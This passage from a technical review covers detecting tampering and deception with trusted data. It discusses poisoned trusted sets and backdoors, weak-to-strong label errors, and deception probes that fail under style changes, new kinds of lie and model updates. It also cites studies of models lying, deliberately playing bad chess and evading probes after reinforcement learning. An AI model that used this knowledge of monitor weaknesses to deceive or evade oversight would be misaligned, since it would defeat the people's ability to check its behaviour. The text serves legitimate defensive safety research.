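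Contamination can do similar damage at much lower overall rates. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, repair backdoored models that match images with text. They alter clean images to disturb the model's representation as much as possible, then train the model to give the altered images their original representations. They tested the repair with 20,000 clean images plus a few that had the attacker's trigger and false label:

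| Poisoned images added | Attack success after repair | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 61.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| 2 | 68.7% | 60.1% |
| 5 | 83.1% | 60.6% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 60.6% |

One bad image is 0.005% of the set, but its label had only 20 clean images, so it made up nearly 5% of the examples with that label. The overall contamination rate can therefore be very misleading. Accuracy on clean images is almost no help in detecting the contamination either, since it stays within a percentage point of 61% throughout. An overseer who inspected a random tenth of the images would have only a 10% chance of finding the bad one.

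Some methods are less fragile. Keenan and colleagues contaminated the trusted set for functional attribution, which scores an output by how closely its loss moves with the losses on trusted examples. On one image classifier, the version that averages over all trusted examples had an AUROC of 0.984 with a clean set, 0.931 when 5% of the set carried the same trigger as the attack, and 0.983 when 5% carried a different trigger.

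Averaging may explain much of this, because a poisoned output that matches 5% of the trusted examples still fails to match the other 95%. Another version, which averages within each class and keeps the highest result, gives more weight to a small matching group, and its score fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878. The other trigger was harmless, which also suggests that contamination mostly hides behaviour of its own kind. This limit helps little in ELK, because the tampering most likely to pass verification is also the tampering the detector most needs to catch.

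### When a strong model learns from flawed labels

Contamination might matter less if a capable model could learn the right answers despite errors in its labels. Research on weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues started in 2023, tests this by training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. The strong model often outperforms its weaker teacher. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is also the one given for easy labels, that the teacher only has to elicit what the student already knows. Burns and colleagues also proposed a loss term that reinforces the strong model's confidence in its own predictions, so that it can keep them when they conflict with the labels.

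This works for some errors and not others. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students that learn linearly from fixed features. In the simplest case, the teacher's error has one part that the student's features can represent and another that they can't:

teacher's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = error with perfect labels + representable part

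The student filters out the part of the teacher's error that it can't represent and inherits the rest in full. It beats the teacher only if the part it filters out is larger than the error it would make with perfect labels. In an example from Li and Cai, two teachers with the same average squared error of 5 produce students with errors of 3 and 6.

With enough data, the student mostly filters out random label errors, because no feature of the input predicts them. But a feature of the input can predict consistent human mistakes. If people always believe a clear camera image, "the camera looks clear" predicts their labels, and a capable model can represent that feature. A more capable student may even inherit more of the teacher's mistakes, since its richer features can express more of them.

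Comparing several teachers doesn't reliably expose an error they share. Suppose two teachers answer 5 and 6 for some input. Their errors are 2 and 3 if the truth is 3, or −2 and −1 if the truth is 7, but they disagree by the same amount either way. Li and Cai construct two such situations in which even unlimited unlabelled data looks the same, although the best way to weight the teachers differs.

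They also prove that correct labels can resolve the ambiguity. The number needed depends on how many distinctions between the teachers are still unresolved, which may be far fewer than the number of features the student has. This resembles semi-verified learning and has the same weakness for ELK, because the correct labels must come from the population the student will be judged on. The proofs also assume squared error and a linear student, so they don't establish how large the effect is in a fine-tuned language model.

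*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that, in its statistical model, training on biased weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer, and that adding data from a second biased source generally doesn't fix this. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) notes that most earlier studies assumed clean data for the task, whereas real teachers and unlabelled data often share systematic biases, such as an association between an animal and its usual background.

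Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that the plain method often left the strong model worse than its weak supervisors when the data changed. They proposed learning how much weight to give each of several supervisors during training, and this beat the alternatives by over 30% on the changed data. The learned weights tended to favour the more accurate supervisors, but by Li and Cai's argument, nothing guarantees this when all the supervisors make the same mistake.

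### Limiting the damage

Robust statistics can reduce the effect of contamination. In the one-activation example, the developers could replace the mean with the median, and the standard deviation with a multiple of the median distance from it. At 10% contamination, tampering would then score about 8.6 instead of 2.9, because a minority of extreme values barely moves a median. When activations have many dimensions, defences can search for outliers along directions where the variance is unusually high, as the quantum entropy method does. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes several defences that remove such outliers, or small tight clusters of examples, without a trusted set.

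Robust statistical methods need the bad examples to be unusual and a minority. Yang and colleagues tested SPECTRE, which uses a robust covariance estimate, and gave it the number of poisoned images and their class. On one dataset of small images, it found at least 97% of the poisoned images in three attacks that poisoned 10% of a class, but only 38% in an attack that poisoned 50%. Their own method, given 30 trusted images per class, found nearly all of the poisoned images in that last attack. A few images that really are clean can therefore provide information that robust statistics can't extract from a heavily contaminated set.

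When no clean set exists, developers can try to sift one out of the contaminated data. Zeng and colleagues' method, Meta-Sift, tries to split the data so that a model trained on one part does badly on the other. Poisoned images tend to conflict with clean ones, so they should end up in the second part. The method repeats this with several models and randomly altered copies of the images, then keeps the examples that most consistently look clean. In tests of twelve attacks on a dataset of 50,000 small images, it selected 1,000 images each time, none of them poisoned. With a sifted set, the Frequency Detector found 88.5% of the poisoned images in one test, compared with 89.3% with a truly clean set and 44.9% with a random selection.

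The selected set can only grow so large before it loses purity. On a dataset of 39,209 traffic signs, the selection stayed highly pure up to about 4,000 images for one attack that changed labels, but only up to about 2,000 for one that changed the images alone. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) gives some evidence that the quality of such data can be adequate, reporting that defences given 10% of a poisoned training set and a step that splits out the clean data did about as well as those given 5% of the training set in clean form.

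Sifting also relies on assumptions that tampering may violate. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) selects its first trusted examples partly by assuming that clean examples outnumber poisoned ones in every class. Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained on clean data will make large errors on poisoned data. In the vault, a model trained on real positives to predict that all the measurements look good would also be right about many fakes, so its errors would do little to distinguish fakes from real positives. Because sifting keeps the examples that conflict least with the rest, it may also discard rare clean examples that would have improved the trusted set's coverage.

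Repeated checks by people can remove many label errors. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 experts from three data-labelling companies and gave each 1,000 images, 10% of them poisoned. The experts caught about 92% of images with only a false label and 89% of those with both a false label and a trigger, but missed more than 86% of the poisoned images whose labels still looked right. They also rejected about 9% of the clean images. One inspection would therefore reduce contamination from 10% to about 1.3% when both the label and the image are altered, still above the 0.8% that defeated I-BAU. When only the image is altered, contamination would fall only to about 9.5%.

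If each check misses a share *q* of the bad examples and the checks fail independently, then *k* checks together miss a share *q*ᵏ. Three checks would reduce an 11% miss rate to about 0.1%. With an 86% miss rate, catching 95% of the bad examples would take 20 checks. If a single objection were enough to reject an image, those 20 checks would also reject about 85% of the clean images.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The experts probably missed the altered images because the changes were too subtle to see, in which case a second person would tend to miss the same ones. If 5% of tampered episodes look perfect to everyone who watches the camera, adding viewers cannot bring the miss rate below 5%. A physical inspection of the vault might, because its errors would have different causes.

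## What happens when deployment differs from the trusted set?

A trusted set can be large and free of contamination but still leave out the long and unfamiliar work that a system also produces in deployment. People choose trusted examples they can check, and these tend to be shorter, simpler and more familiar than the rest. Roger and colleagues built this difference into their benchmark by trusting only short functions, easy vault templates and simply written stories.

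### Rare cases and absent ones

Suppose a system writes 10,000 programs. Reviewers can verify most of the short ones, a few of the medium ones and none of the long ones:

| Programs | Written | Verified | Share of trusted set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 5,000 | 4,500 | 88% | 0.57 |
| Medium | 4,000 | 600 | 12% | 3.4 |
| Long | 1,000 | 0 | 0% | Undefined |

Each type's weight is its share of all the programs divided by its share of the trusted set. If the developers multiply each example's penalty by its type's weight during training, a medium program counts six times as much as a short one, so the two types count in the same proportion as they occur among all the programs. Reweighting can't help with the long programs, because the trusted set contains none.

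It also assumes that the 600 verified medium programs are like the 3,400 unverified ones. Reviewers probably verified the clearest ones, so the trusted set, in which medium programs are already rare, may contain none that are hard to follow. If reviewers had verified only six medium programs, those six would have to represent all 4,000, and one odd example could change the detector considerably.

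By definition, a clean trusted set contains no examples of successful tampering. Some methods correct a misleading shortcut by giving extra weight to training examples where it fails. Roger and colleagues point out that these methods can't work directly here, because the overseer has no known tampered examples to emphasize.

### A limit on the error in use

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a learner that has plenty of labelled examples from one population but few or none from the population that matters. For any classifier in a given class, such as all the linear probes on one layer, they prove that

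error in use ≤ error on trusted data + ½*d* + λ

The two errors are the shares of examples that the classifier gets wrong in each population. The divergence *d* measures how much the populations differ, based on how often pairs of classifiers in the class disagree. The largest gap between a pair's disagreement rate on trusted data and its rate in use, over all pairs, is ½*d*. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of the two errors that any single classifier in the class achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the class works well in both settings, so a good result on trusted data gives little assurance about performance in use.

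Suppose the class contains the outcome rule and the measurement rule, which agree on all trusted data and disagree on 10% of the data in use. (The vault benchmark has the same proportion, with 2,000 fakes among 20,000 untrusted programs.) This pair alone makes ½*d* at least 0.10. The outcome rule is always right, so λ is 0. If no other pair has a larger gap, the bound for either rule is

error in use ≤ 0 + 0.10 + 0 = 0.10

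The measurement rule's error in use is exactly 10% and the outcome rule's is 0, but the bound is the same for both. More trusted data can't lower the bound, because the error on trusted data is already zero. An overseer who doesn't know which rule is right can still conclude that wherever the two disagree, one of them is wrong. Since they disagree on 10% of the examples in use, their error rates add up to at least 10%, and at least one rule is wrong on 5% or more of those examples.

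Estimating the divergence doesn't require true labels. The overseer can train a classifier to tell trusted examples from examples in use, and Ben-David and colleagues show that the best such classifier gives a simpler version of the divergence:

simpler divergence = 2 × (1 − error on trusted examples − error on examples in use)

If the classifier misidentifies 5% of each group, the result is 1.8. For linear probes, *d* is at least as large as this simpler version, so ½*d* is at least 0.9 and the bound allows an error of 90%. In the function dataset, a rule that counts lines would separate the two sets perfectly. If the class includes such a rule, *d* reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound allows any error rate.

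Choosing trusted examples because they are short or simple makes them easy to recognise, which tends to make the bound useless. The detector may still work, because a function's length may not affect how the detector judges its correctness, and the bound covers the worst pair of classifiers in the class even if training would never produce them.

With a limited number of unlabelled examples, the overseer must also allow for error in the estimate of *d*. The theorem does this by adding

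4√[(2*v* ln(2*m*) + ln(2/δ)) / *m*]

where *m* is the number of unlabelled examples from each population, δ is the chance that the bound fails, and *v* measures how flexible the class is. For linear probes on 4,096 activations, *v* is 4,097. With 20,000 examples from each population and a 5% chance of failure, this term is about 8.3, although an error rate can't exceed 1. And without labels from deployment, the overseer can't measure λ at all. The theorem is therefore more useful for identifying what transfer depends on than for certifying a detector.

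### Broader stories and unfamiliar actions

Roger and colleagues tested how much the choice of trusted examples matters by making two variants of their stories. In the first, they dropped the instruction to write trusted stories in very simple language. The evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes worked reasonably well with and without the instruction, so their success didn't depend on that difference in style.

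In the second variant, a story counted as trusted if it contained none of 14 words, including "hack", "fake", "bank" and "auditor". Both probes solved this variant completely, as far as the researchers could measure. But they had designed it to be easy and had changed other things too. The AIs in these stories usually made money in ways that didn't sound like tampering, no outsiders tried to mislead the auditor, and the prompts differed in smaller ways. We therefore can't tell from this result how much the word filter contributed.

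A word filter can collect a more varied trusted set with little effort, since nobody has to read the stories. It also guarantees that certain words appear only in untrusted stories. A probe that learned to recognise "fake" or "phish" could separate the trusted stories from many of those with contradictory measurements, but it would miss a scheme described in other words.

A quarter of the vault's templates were held out to test the detectors on unfamiliar actions. The detectors scored about as well on programs whose hard actions came only from these templates as on familiar programs. Roger and colleagues suggest that such detectors might catch new kinds of catastrophe in deployment, but they left a detailed study for later.

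This is encouraging, but the new actions weren't very different from the old ones. The same people wrote all the templates for the same small vault, and the untrusted data still contained the other three-quarters of the hard ones. A detector that had seen a program replace the function that reports shine might well recognise one that replaces the function that reports hardness. The test doesn't show whether it would recognise a different kind of trick.

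### Three ways in which real data is harder

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (February 2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues argued that the usual test datasets are too convenient. They used data with three complications to test methods that use labels from an easy task and methods that use no labels. They ran the tests on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, before any training to follow instructions. For the easy task, they trained a linear probe on true and false statements about which of two numbers is larger.

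The first complication was a feature that stands out more than the truth. Each test item gave a school mathematics problem with one right and one wrong solution, and the method had to pick the right one. When the prompt added that a professor believed one of the two answers, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy more because it is more prominent in the model's activations.

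In another test, the prompt asked whether a political statement was factually correct. Except for methods that combined many probes, every method, including the probe trained on number comparisons, gave answers that matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Number comparisons have no political leaning, so the easy labels couldn't teach the probe to ignore political leaning.

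The second complication was a training set with few or no malicious examples. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which was either trying to do its task or secretly downloading and running a harmless stand-in for malware. The methods had to rank safe sequences above malicious ones after training on unlabelled data in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. The 99% and 100% sets resemble a collection of verified episodes, where tampering is rare or absent.

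When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method trained on them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons didn't use these sequences, so their balance didn't affect it. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter model, where another method reached 0.75 with balanced data. A probe trained on a very simple trusted set can therefore work on a distant task, but success on one model doesn't guarantee success on another.

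The command data also has a flaw. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but none in the malicious ones, so some of a detector's success could come from recognising the weaker model's commands.

A one-sided set doesn't always do harm, and the effect can depend on which side is missing. Contrast-consistent search, a label-free method that compares a statement with its negation, did as well or better on mathematics when every solution in its training data was wrong, but significantly worse when every solution was right. The researchers had expected harm in both cases because the method first subtracts the average activation for "yes" answers and the average for "no" answers. If every solution is right, every "yes" is true and every "no" is false, so the subtraction should also remove much of the information about truth. The same reasoning applies when every solution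 is wrong, and the paper doesn't explain why the method still did well in that case.

The third complication was questions without a definite answer. A trusted set contains only questions that somebody could answer, so a detector fitted to it never sees the other kind. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions such as how a country should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the opinions middling scores and keep very high or very low ones for the mathematics. They measured this with

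relative confidence = ½ × variance of mathematics scores / variance of the equal mixture

This measure is 50% if the method scores both kinds of question the same way, and it approaches 100% if the opinions all get nearly the same middling score. Every method tested was below 60%, even though some had AUROCs above 0.8 on the mathematics. The mixture is artificial, and some methods mostly separated the two sources of questions instead of judging the answers. Still, an overseer who saw only the good mathematics scores would have no warning that the method gave equally confident scores to questions of opinion. Combining methods gave only a partial improvement.

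### New styles and new kinds of lie

Some differences are easy to correct once the developers know about them. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained linear probes to detect deception in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have between 1 and 27 billion parameters. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data but collapsed when Kumar applied eight changes of style to the text. Adding restyled examples to the training data fixed most of this, and the new probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen.

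Probes on larger models had seemed more fragile than those on smaller ones, but training on restyled data worked at both 4 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar concludes that the fragility came from narrow training data rather than from linear probes themselves. This is encouraging for developers who use trusted sets, because they can often rewrite a verified example in another style without changing its label.

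Trusted examples of a new kind of deception are harder to supply. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of open models in 12 settings. They counted an answer given under pressure as a lie only if it contradicted what the model had said when asked neutrally. Depending on the setting, models denied abilities they had, deliberately played bad chess moves, agreed with a user's mistake, or gave a false account of how they had reached an answer.

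The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to judge whether a transcript contained a lie, using half the types of lie for training. On those types, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the other half, it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model without fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples, and combining more datasets didn't help with new types.

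When detectors did transfer, it was between behaviors that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on models that denied being able to draw pictures in text also worked on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involved a claimed lack of ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't work on role-play. The labels may be part of the problem, because about a quarter of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed them with full information. Some of the supposed lies may have been confusion, or a model playing a part.

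*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers a more detailed explanation of such failures. It breaks a probe's input into separate directions and finds that those the probe weights most heavily seem to represent surface features of its training data, while the directions that transfer seem to represent the same contrast more abstractly. The wording of the training prompts also matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* reports that the instructions given to the model while fitting a deception probe explain about 70% of the probe's performance.

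These results suggest that a trusted set needs variety in any feature that could otherwise serve as a shortcut. Kumar's eight styles provided that variety for style. In Hopkins and colleagues' experiment, half of the types of lie were not enough to represent the rest. Their larger models did much better without any training. Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when simply asked whether a transcript contained a lie. But asking relies on the model answering honestly, which an overseer can't assume in ELK.

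### When the model changes after the trusted set was collected

Developers usually change a model after deploying it. Further training alters its activations, so a probe fitted to the old activations may be inaccurate on the new ones. It also alters the model's behaviour, so the verified episodes may no longer be representative.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured the first effect in two open models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters. Duan fitted linear probes that detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and the difference between unsafe requests and ones that only sound unsafe. The probes then stayed fixed while the models changed. In the results, a large drop is a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05:

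| Update | Large drops | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Storing the weights less precisely (quantization) | 1.9% | 0% |
| Light fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| Light fine-tuning of a quantized model | 54% | 14% |

Probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of all tests, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from ones that only sound unsafe. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, an October 2026 paper, fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on only 256 examples of refusing requests lowered the scores of standard probes by 8.1 points.

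The information usually survived these updates. New probes that Duan fitted to the updated models recovered most of the lost performance. Duan also found a way to repair the original probes without labels. Developers run the same inputs through the old and new models, learn a map from the new activations to the old ones, and apply the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired all 111 failed probes Duan tried it on, although a repair only had to recover half of the lost AUROC to count as a success.

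A model that is still in training can change much more. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Rotating the activations back recovered about half of the lost performance, and full recovery needed a more complicated map. A probe fitted at one point in such training would soon be useless without regular recalibration.

Other updates change models far less, and the effect depends on the stage of training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a model recognises that it is being tested. In two Olmo models, the probe's direction had a cosine of only 0.72 or 0.83 with the corresponding direction in the base model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions. Between later stages of training, the cosine was at least 0.998. An old probe can still work after the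 direction changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful prompts could carry over to models trained on another model's outputs.

How well a probe transfers also depends on where in the text it reads activations. *Represented but misread* (2026) found that probes trained on base models to identify who wrote a text worked almost as well on the models' final versions when they read activations within the text. They did less well when they read activations where the model forms its answer. Similarly, in Jayabahu's game, probes on the final layer followed the prescribed answer instead of the truth.

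A probe that still ranks examples correctly can become unusable if its cut-off is out of date. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set cut-offs at which probes for harmful prompts flagged 1% of harmless ones, then replaced the underlying model with a later public version. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. Wherever this rate at least doubled or fell by half, the AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones, changed by no more than 0.0058.

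If the scores of harmless prompts followed a normal distribution, adding about 1.3 standard deviations to every score would raise the share of harmless prompts above the cut-off from about 1% to about 15%, because the cut-off would be only 1.0 standard deviations above their average instead of 2.3. The AUROC would stay the same, because the order of the scores wouldn't change.

Shire and Kim could correct this by running stored harmless prompts through the new model and choosing a new cut-off. In nine comparisons, this returned the false-alarm rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target on average. Duan's kind of realignment restored the rate less reliably. One version of the map left it off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests, and another did so in 13. A trusted set of harmless examples is therefore worth keeping after an update, even if the probe's ranking still looks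 good.

The stored prompts work so well because a harmless prompt remains harmless whichever model reads it. Other trusted labels can become wrong when the model changes. For example, Mallen and colleagues' method relies on contexts in which the model answers truthfully, and further training could change its answers there. The overseer would then have to verify the answers again before refitting the probe. The refitted probe could also pass every trusted test but follow the wrong label elsewhere, as some probes did in Jayabahu's comparison of fifteen prompt wordings.

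Reinforcement learning can be especially damaging, but the evidence is mixed. *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues that Jayabahu cites, reports that deception probes averaged an AUROC of 0.376 outside their training domain after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Nothing in that training rewarded the models for fooling the probe. The average covers four models, and the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.261. Jayabahu's own experiments suggest that a score below 0.5 doesn't prove the model had lost or hidden the truth, though they don't establish what happened in that study. By contrast, in a preliminary test for the paper on distilled models, some models trained by reinforcement learning had activations almost identical to those of their base models, with cosines of at least 0.9998.

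Changes in behaviour are harder to correct for than changes in activations. Suppose a vault system did nothing but lock doors in the episodes people verified, and further training then taught it to rewrite the function that reports the diamond's shine. The developers can run the old episodes through the updated model, refit the probe and reset the cut-off, and every old label will still be right. But none of those episodes contains a rewritten function, so the trusted set will lack the new behaviour however often they recalibrate.

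## How can coverage be widened or checked without ground truth?

When a system behaves in ways that no trusted example covers, the overseer needs either examples of the new behaviour or a method that works without them. The most direct approach is to stage the missing cases and label them.

### Staged tampering

Roger and colleagues suggest that people could stage partial tampering, or that a copy of the system could tamper in a safer environment.

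An example of partial tampering doesn't distinguish the outcome rule from the measurement rule. Suppose a program removes the diamond and fakes the vault's shine reading, but leaves the other two readings alone. The outcome rule rejects the program because the diamond is gone, and the measurement rule rejects it because two readings look bad. The example is useful only if the developers label it "tampering" and train an evidence-of-tampering probe on it. One advantage of staged examples over naturally occurring contradictions is that everyone knows they involve tampering and not an ordinary bug.

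Full tampering does break the tie, but only if someone knows what really happened. In a test environment, developers may be able to look up the answer. Roger and colleagues could check whether the vault's list still held a "Diamond" object after each program ran. A real building has no such list, so the environments that give reliable labels are likely to differ from those where the system will be used.

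A detector could learn those differences instead of the tampering. If all the tampered episodes come from a test environment and all the honest ones from ordinary use, a detector can fit the labels perfectly just by recognizing the test environment. Developers can remove this shortcut by collecting honest episodes from the test environment too. For example, a team that stages thefts can also stage nights when nothing happens.

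That still doesn't make the staged tampering realistic, because people can only stage tricks they can think of. A copy that loses little reward for contradictory measurements also gains less from predicting whether the overseer will notice, so its activations may differ from those of a system that tampers carefully.

The vault detectors coped with unfamiliar actions, but Hopkins and colleagues' lie detectors improved little on new types of lie, so developers can't assume that training on staged tampering will transfer to other kinds. If they stage five kinds, they can train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each kind has been left out once. A low score would be a clear warning that the detector may miss new kinds of tampering, but a high score would show only that it transfers between kinds that people thought of.

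### Learning rules that disagree

Developers can search the untrusted data for cases that the trusted set leaves undecided, instead of guessing what tampering will look like. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduced a method for this called DivDis. In its running example, every training picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, so a classifier could go by the animal or by the background. One labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which is right.

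DivDis trains one network with two or more outputs, called heads. Every head learns to predict the trusted labels. On the unlabelled data, training also penalises each pair of heads for their mutual information, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

mutual information = sum over answers *a*, *b* of *p*(*a*, *b*) × ln[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))]

The mutual information between two heads' answers is zero when the answers are statistically independent. Lee and colleagues chose independence over maximum disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another head relies on the same feature. An optional penalty keeps each head's share of "yes" answers close to an expected value, so a head can't answer "yes" to every unlabelled example.

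The developers then rank the unlabelled examples by how much the heads disagree, get true labels for the top few, and keep the head that is right most often. Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every training waterbird was over water and every landbird over land. On the worst combination of bird and background, DivDis was 82.4% accurate. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8%, and adding the selection step raised this only to 36.0%. Labels for choosing between rules therefore help little unless training has produced rules that really differ.

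Independence is a poor target for tampering detection. In the vault, the outcome rule accepts 40% of the untrusted programs and the measurement rule accepts 50%. If the rules were independent, both would accept 20% of the programs. Instead, both accept 40%, because every real positive satisfies both rules. Their mutual information is about 0.42, so DivDis would penalise the pair of rules the overseer wants to find. *Agree to Disagree*, a 2022 paper, trains models to differ as much as possible on the new data, which is an even worse fit for the vault.

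ACE, the method that Daniels and colleagues tested on the vault and the stories, asks for disagreement on only some of the examples. Two classifiers learn the trusted labels. Let *p*₁ be the probability that the first gives to "genuine" for an untrusted program, and *p*₂ the probability that the second gives. Since tampering makes failures look like successes, the relevant disagreement is

disagreement = (1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂

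Suppose one program has a *p*₁ of 0.6 and a *p*₂ of 0.9, a second has 0.9 and 0.95, and a third has 0.3 and 0.2. Their disagreement scores are 0.36, 0.095 and 0.14. If ACE can pick only one program, it picks the first, trains the first classifier to call it fake and the second classifier to call it genuine, and leaves the other two programs alone. ACE repeats this on every batch, and the share of programs it picks rises gradually from zero to a minimum rate of disagreement that the developers choose.

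ACE amplifies whatever small differences the classifiers start with, including any unrelated to tampering. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may end up disagreeing over an unrelated feature. They think this may be more likely in tampering detection, where all the untrusted data is harder than the trusted data.

The chosen rate also matters. The two vault rules disagree on 2,000 of the 20,000 untrusted programs. If the developers set the minimum at 50%, ACE would push the classifiers to disagree on 10,000, and at least 8,000 of those would not be fakes. Daniels and colleagues propose training with increasingly high rates until the loss on held-out data gets clearly worse. This method gave a very strong signal on synthetic images and a moderate one on more realistic images, but they used the true answers to decide what counted as clearly worse.

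Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that DivDis and the method from *Agree to Disagree* depend heavily on the unlabelled data. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the mix of examples moved away from the one that suited the method. DivDis did best when the true and misleading rules agreed on half the unlabelled examples, whereas the vault's two rules agree on 90%. DivDis still beat the simple baselines on the vault and the stories, but ACE did better.

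Checking can only select from the rules that training found. Benoit and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from learning more than two rules, but Lee and colleagues had found some benefit on collages of four images, where any one of the four could predict the label. With four heads instead of two, the best accuracy for the hardest image rose from 51.5% to 53.4%. Chance is 50%, and a model trained directly on that image reached 68.7%.

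### Ten checks between two rules

Suppose training has produced two rules for the 10,000 good-looking vault programs. Rule A mostly follows the diamond, and rule B accepts everything that looks good:

| Programs | Number | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 7,625 | accept | accept |
| Genuine | 375 | reject | accept |
| Fake | 1,500 | reject | accept |
| Fake | 500 | accept | accept |

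The rules disagree on 1,875 programs, and A is correct on 1,500 of them, or 80%. The overseer picks ten of these programs at random, has each one thoroughly inspected, and keeps the rule that is correct more often. A has about a 97% chance of winning, B has a 0.6% chance, and there is a 2.6% chance of a tie.

Ten programs picked at random from all 10,000 would include fewer than two disagreements on average, and none at all about 13% of the time. Lee and colleagues give a bound for random checks. To find the best of *N* rules with a chance of failure of at most δ, it is enough to check

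*m* = 2 ln(2*N*/δ) / Δ²

examples, where Δ is the gap in accuracy between the best rule and the next best. On all 10,000 programs, A is right 91.25% of the time and B 80%, so a 5% chance of failure requires about 690 checks. On the disagreements alone, the gap is 60 points and the bound falls to 25. The bound is cautious, since ten checks already give A a 97% chance.

Checking the programs that a single detector is least sure about would be a mistake. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) shows in a toy example that a classifier that has learned a misleading rule can be highly confident where it is wrong, so a search for uncertain cases misses those errors. A detector using Rule B would likewise be confident about all 2,000 fakes.

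Two problems remain even if the overseer chooses the checks well. Both rules accept the last 500 fakes in the table, so checking the cases where the rules disagree cannot reveal them. Also, if the tampering fools the inspectors as well as the instruments, the inspectors will label every fake "safe", B will appear to be right on all ten programs, and the overseer will confidently keep the wrong rule.

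### Combining easy labels with unlabelled data

Labels on easy examples could replace checks that take a lot of effort. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe to minimise two penalties together, one for errors on labelled number comparisons and one from contrast-consistent search on unlabelled examples of the hard task. They hoped to use the unlabelled examples to find features that were prominent in the hard task, and the easy labelled examples to rule out the irrelevant ones.

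They also pooled 128 or 256 probes, made from random directions or from the directions in which the activations varied most. One way of weighting the pool used no labels. It added the probes one at a time and reversed any probe that disagreed with the pool so far on more than half of the examples. The other way gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task:

weight ∝ e^((AUROC on easy task − 0.5) / 0.1)

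If three probes had AUROCs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 on the easy task of comparing numbers, they would get about 94%, 5% and 2% of the weight. This weighting helps only if probes that do well on the easy task also do well on the hard one.

Pooling helped in the stress test with political statements, but only when the pools were made from the directions of greatest variation. The benefit didn't extend to online comments. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, every method except one based on prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as explicitness, or more closely. A pool weighted by consensus is especially prone to this error, because its members can agree on a prominent feature other than the one the prompt asked about.

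Adding unlabelled data to the easy labels could also make a probe worse. On the computer commands, when at least 99% of the unlabelled sequences were safe, the probe trained on both had an AUROC at least 0.12 lower on the larger model than the probe trained only on the easy labels, which came from number comparisons. For methods that used no labels, Canavan and colleagues used the true answers to choose which end of the score meant "true", so an overseer without those answers might do worse than these results suggest.

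They warn that such failures may go unnoticed until they become catastrophic, because these methods are most useful where nobody has the labels to test them.

### Rehearsing on the hardest trusted examples

An overseer can simulate the move to harder cases in deployment by keeping the hardest trusted examples out of training and testing the detector on them. In the function dataset, where trusted functions have at most four lines, the developers could train on those with up to three lines and test on those with four. If the detector fails this test, they have no reason to rely on it for functions of forty lines.

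Passing the rehearsal is much weaker evidence, because the measurement rule would also get every four-line function right. The rehearsal tests whether a detector can handle harder examples, but not tampering. Adding a kind of staged tampering that the detector hasn't seen would test both.

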